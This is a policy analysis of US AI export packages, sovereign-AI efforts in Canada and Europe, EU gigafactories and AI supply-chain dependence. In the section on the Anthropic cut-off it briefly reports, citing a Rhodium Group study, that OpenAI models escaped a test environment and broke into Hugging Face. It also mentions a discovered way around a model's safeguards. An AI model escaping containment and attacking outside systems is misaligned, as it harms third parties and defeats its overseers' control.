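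The selection rules require companies to explain why their offer would advance American interests, but not to show that they would stay out of the market without help. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. This suggests it didn't need Washington to introduce it to foreign officials, though it doesn't prove that Salesforce would have expanded to more countries unaided.

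On-demand applications could make the problem better or worse. In March, ITA said the groups applying this way would respond to opportunities the programme itself had identified, which might draw companies to a country they had ignored. But a company could also bring in a contract it was about to sign and ask for a faster licence.

The US government argues that American companies lose business because foreign governments find them hard to buy from. Brandon Remington, a Commerce official, made this argument in Meridian International Center's *Global Business Briefing with Mr. Brandon Remington*, which lists as obstacles complicated procurement, uncertain regulation and competing full-stack offers from countries such as China. In Egypt, American diplomats had to put together a proposal after Huawei had already bid, which a team with a finished proposal would have spared them.

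That is a good argument for having a menu, but some of the administration's other language may deter buyers. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, offered the world a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" and said the programme would cement America's position as the "indispensable engine" of AI. A government that wants sovereign AI because it fears depending on Washington will notice that an indispensable America undercuts the promise of sovereignty.

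The largest sales do not seem to need the programme. A week after naming the packages, Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The announcement does not mention the export packages. Like the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, Qatar is rich enough to get its own agreement, with its own security conditions.

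The programme matters more for countries that can pay for a system but cannot attract that sort of attention. Malaysia may be the first real test, since the White House has said the programme will supply the country's government cloud. Winter-Levy and Tawil's objection seems to apply there, because American companies were already in the market. But if Telekom Malaysia builds the cloud on American hardware after the government considered Huawei's, Washington's offer may well have changed the result.

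## Europe and Canada look for a third supplier

Malaysia considered Huawei's chips and then received an American offer. Canada and much of Europe want an alternative to both Chinese and American AI. They already have plenty of American AI, and their governments worry about relying on it too heavily.

### Carney and Joly at Davos

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, addressed the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026, the day Semafor published Porat's warning. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that the American-led order was "not coming back" and that great powers were using tariffs and supply chains as weapons. He expected allies to "diversify to hedge against uncertainty".

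Carney said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, including Google. Porat feared that American companies would be absent, while Carney worried about having no alternative to them.

Shortly after the speech, Porat joined a panel with Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister. Joly called American trade pressure a "wake-up call", according to Digital Watch. She promised C$81 billion over five years for a defence industry that would build its own drones and AI, in addition to spreading trade across more partners and backing the AI company Cohere.

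Canada's approach to China partly fits Porat's warning. Carney had visited Beijing the week before, agreed a trade deal and called China more "predictable" than America, according to Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026). But American companies were present in Canada. Tariffs and threats had pushed Carney to look elsewhere, and the AI partners he named were democracies.

Canada has its own AI model developer, Cohere, but it depends on American chips and an American data-centre operator. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere up to C$240 million to buy computing power in Canada. Cohere turned to CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, to run the data centre.

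### The Anthropic cut-off

In June 2026 the US government gave its allies a concrete reason to worry when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. The company called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026).

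The suspension followed the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so Washington had a security reason for acting. But European customers had no say in the decision, and they lost a service they were using. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) included the words "wake-up call" in its headline. Nolan (2026) reported in *At VivaTech, AI hype gives way to harder questions* that Europeans at a Paris technology conference days later were "still reeling", though they disagreed about what sovereignty meant.

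This is a clear case of American absence, and it affected countries that had already chosen American AI. Anthropic was in the market until the US government intervened.

Some of the benefit probably went to China. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, argues that the episode made open-weight models more attractive and that Chinese developers lead in those models. It describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face turned to closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then contained the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

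Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could control, and the best one available was Chinese. A good enough open-weight model from the French developer Mistral or an American company would have met the same need. The example therefore supports the case for more suppliers as much as it supports Porat's warning about China.

### Seven gigafactories

Europe's most expensive response is a plan for data centres. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids, due by 12 November, to build up to seven "gigafactories" that companies, researchers and public bodies could use. Eighteen member states had signed a joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

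Several of those states and EuroHPC, the EU body for shared supercomputers, will jointly buy computing time from the winners, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The builders will therefore have some customers from the start. Brookings expects the first sites to open around mid-2028.

The headline budget is €30 billion (about $35 billion), with up to €10 billion from governments and the rest from private investors. Most of that public money is not yet certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at about €1 billion, which member states should match. Any further EU money depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

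Even the full €30 billion is only about two months of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. Much of it would also leave Europe. The tender asks for at least 75,000 advanced AI chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three:

4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 = 600,000 chips

At the $40,000 each assumed earlier, the chips would cost $24 billion, nearly 70% of the budget. No European company sells a comparable chip in such numbers, so most of that money would probably go to Nvidia or another American designer.

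The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (November 2026). Rhodium Group cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75% of AI computing in April 2025 and China 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

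The gigafactories would fall far short of closing that gap. Nvidia shipped about 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. If the world added only that many each year from 2026 to 2030, the total would be 30 million, and 15% of that would be 4.5 million. The seven sites would supply 600,000, or 2% of the total. Their share would be even smaller if chip sales keep growing.

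Europe could more easily reach 15% if it counted data centres in Europe owned by Microsoft and Google. Those data centres would help a hospital that wants a fast connection and local storage, but they would not make Europe less dependent on American companies.

### Mistral and its suppliers

Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's best-known developer of language models and publishes the weights of some of them. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025. Mistral has since expanded into running models, including those from other developers, for customers on computers in Europe.

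Brookings sees this as France's most important contribution to European AI, but notes Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. Mistral gives a ministry a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese, but it depends on a long chain of other suppliers. Losing one of them would not always have an immediate effect. The table covers a hypothetical ministry that runs a Mistral model in a gigafactory.

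| Layer | Likely source | If the supply stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Office software around the model | Often an American company | Online services could stop at once |
| Model | Mistral | Copies of open-weight versions would keep working |
| Data centre | A consortium in the EU | The ministry would have to move its work elsewhere |
| AI chips | American design, mostly made in Taiwan | Installed chips would keep running, without replacements |
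| Memory in the chips | South Korea and the United States | New chips would become scarce |
| Fibre-optic cable | Several countries, often using Chinese germanium | Expansion would slow |

According to Rhodium Group, China controls about 79% of the world's production of germanium, a metal used in the core of optical fibres. Europe can therefore depend on China even if it uses no Huawei chips or Chinese AI models. A germanium shortage would delay new data centres, whereas the order to Anthropic stopped work already under way.

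The *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides AI supply into 14 layers and 137 elements, then compares countries' positions with their policies. It finds that government policies tend to focus on familiar things such as language models and overlook less visible parts of the chain such as materials, packaging and networking hardware.

They also separate what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Neither having the companies nor hosting the activity is enough to give a government control. A gigafactory would bring more of the activity to Europe, but it would not give Europe a company that designs the chips.

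American companies sell "sovereign" products of their own to meet this demand. Chang (2026) writes in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* that a Stanford University report found that such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often still leave buyers dependent on US vendors. Buyers gain more control over where their data is and which law applies, but not over the underlying technology.

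### Rhodium Group's scores

Rhodium Group compared the United States, its partners and China across eight layers, from raw materials to applications. For most products it started with each side's share of world supply, counted by where production takes place. Where it lacked that information, it used the location of company headquarters. It then converted the shares to a scale from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant), which works out as:

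score = 4 × share of supply

The United States and its partners make 83% of the machines that etch chips, for example, so they score 3.3 for that product. Rhodium Group averaged the product scores within each part of a layer, then averaged the parts. For some layers it also considered the size of the market or technical ability. The score for models combines test results with downloads of open-weight models.

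| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The partners are the EU, Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. Europe and Canada alone would score lower than the group in most layers.

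The United States scores only 0.7 for semiconductors, despite being home to Nvidia, because the score covers the manufacture of chips, materials and tools, and Nvidia has its chips made abroad. Downloads account for much of China's lead in models. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, compared with 31% for American models, although American models remained the most capable.

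The partners are strong in chips and chipmaking equipment. America needs both, but a hospital can't use ASML's chipmaking machines to run a language model. The partners score 0.2 or less in cloud computing, models and applications, which a ministry deals with most directly. The zero for cloud can't be literally true, since European cloud companies exist, but they are tiny compared with Amazon and Microsoft.

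Rhodium Group concludes that middle powers (countries with some weight but much less than the United States or China) will struggle to achieve credible sovereignty in some layers. It has left testing their plans in detail to later work. It accepts that they have good reasons to fear coercion, but warns that separate national projects divide demand and duplicate data centres.

In its pessimistic scenario for 2035, governments try to become independent of America, discover that they can't afford it, and quietly accept Chinese money and parts, which is the outcome Porat feared. The scenario is a thought experiment rather than a forecast. It is more plausible for network equipment and devices, which China can export in bulk, than for AI chips, which China is short of.

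### The case for partial independence

Complete independence looks impossible from Rhodium Group's scores, but hardly any government is aiming for it. Project Liberty's *Building Digital Infrastructure Ready for the AI Era* draws on interviews and surveys with 13 governments, none of which thought a country could control every layer. The disagreement is over whether controlling a few layers is worth the money.

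*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a paper by Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) for the British think tank Chatham House, describes four approaches. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share control with other countries or hedge by using AI from several places. The Emirates aligned with the United States. Singapore is hedging by building language models on both Google's and Alibaba's. Carney is trying to share control by cooperating with other democracies.

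Brookings makes the best case for a mixture of these. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea keep enough capacity of their own, and enough freedom to switch, that no single supplier can dictate to them. They would still buy American chips and use cheap Chinese models where that is safe, but would concentrate their own efforts on factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

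A modest version of this resembles insurance. Suppose a tax office depends on an American closed model, and losing it without warning would cost €20 million. Keeping a tested open-weight model ready on European servers costs €500,000 a year. If the backup would prevent the whole loss, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above:

€500,000 ÷ €20 million = 2.5%

These figures are invented, but after June 2026 a chance of 2.5% doesn't seem far-fetched. The same calculation makes a national chip industry much harder to justify, because it would cost many billions and take years to match Nvidia. The ability to switch models is the cheapest protection, and a government can have it well before the first gigafactory opens.

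The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has shown that a public body can leave an American supplier, at least for ordinary software. In October 2025 it finished moving its email from Microsoft's Exchange and Outlook to Open-Xchange, made by a German company, and Thunderbird, a free email program. The state government said the move covered more than 40,000 mailboxes and over 100 million emails and calendar entries.

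Thunderbird comes from a subsidiary of the American Mozilla Foundation, so Schleswig-Holstein still uses American software. But Thunderbird's code is open, and nobody in the United States can switch off the state's copies. Schleswig-Holstein reduced its dependence on Microsoft without turning to China, though email is easier to replace than AI because good free alternatives have existed for decades.

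Governments could do more through such purchases than through subsidies. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work, according to Brookings. Committing 1% of that to suppliers they could control or replace would create €20 billion of demand each year, twice the total public money planned for the gigafactories. A law the Commission proposed in June 2026 would have public bodies consider more than price when they buy cloud services and AI, but Brookings doubts that the draft would change many decisions.

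Brookings contrasts two earlier European projects. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and airlines that had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, an attempt to link European cloud providers, produced standards and pilot projects but no rival to the big American companies. The gigafactories are closer to Airbus in that public bodies will buy computing time, but seven separate consortia may compete for the same customers.

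The more ambitious version of the plan has serious problems, which Brookings largely admits. It would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than European governments have agreed to raise. It would also leave Europe and Canada dependent on Nvidia. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings presents as a model, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

Washington may also object. The EU joined the Pax Silica partnership in late June 2026. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The main target appeared to be a new Chinese-led AI organisation. But the draft did not name China, and its wording could also cover a European or Japanese project.

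It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter. If it enforced such a rule, Europe would be in a weak position to refuse, because it needs about 600,000 AI chips for its gigafactories and would have to buy most of them from American companies.
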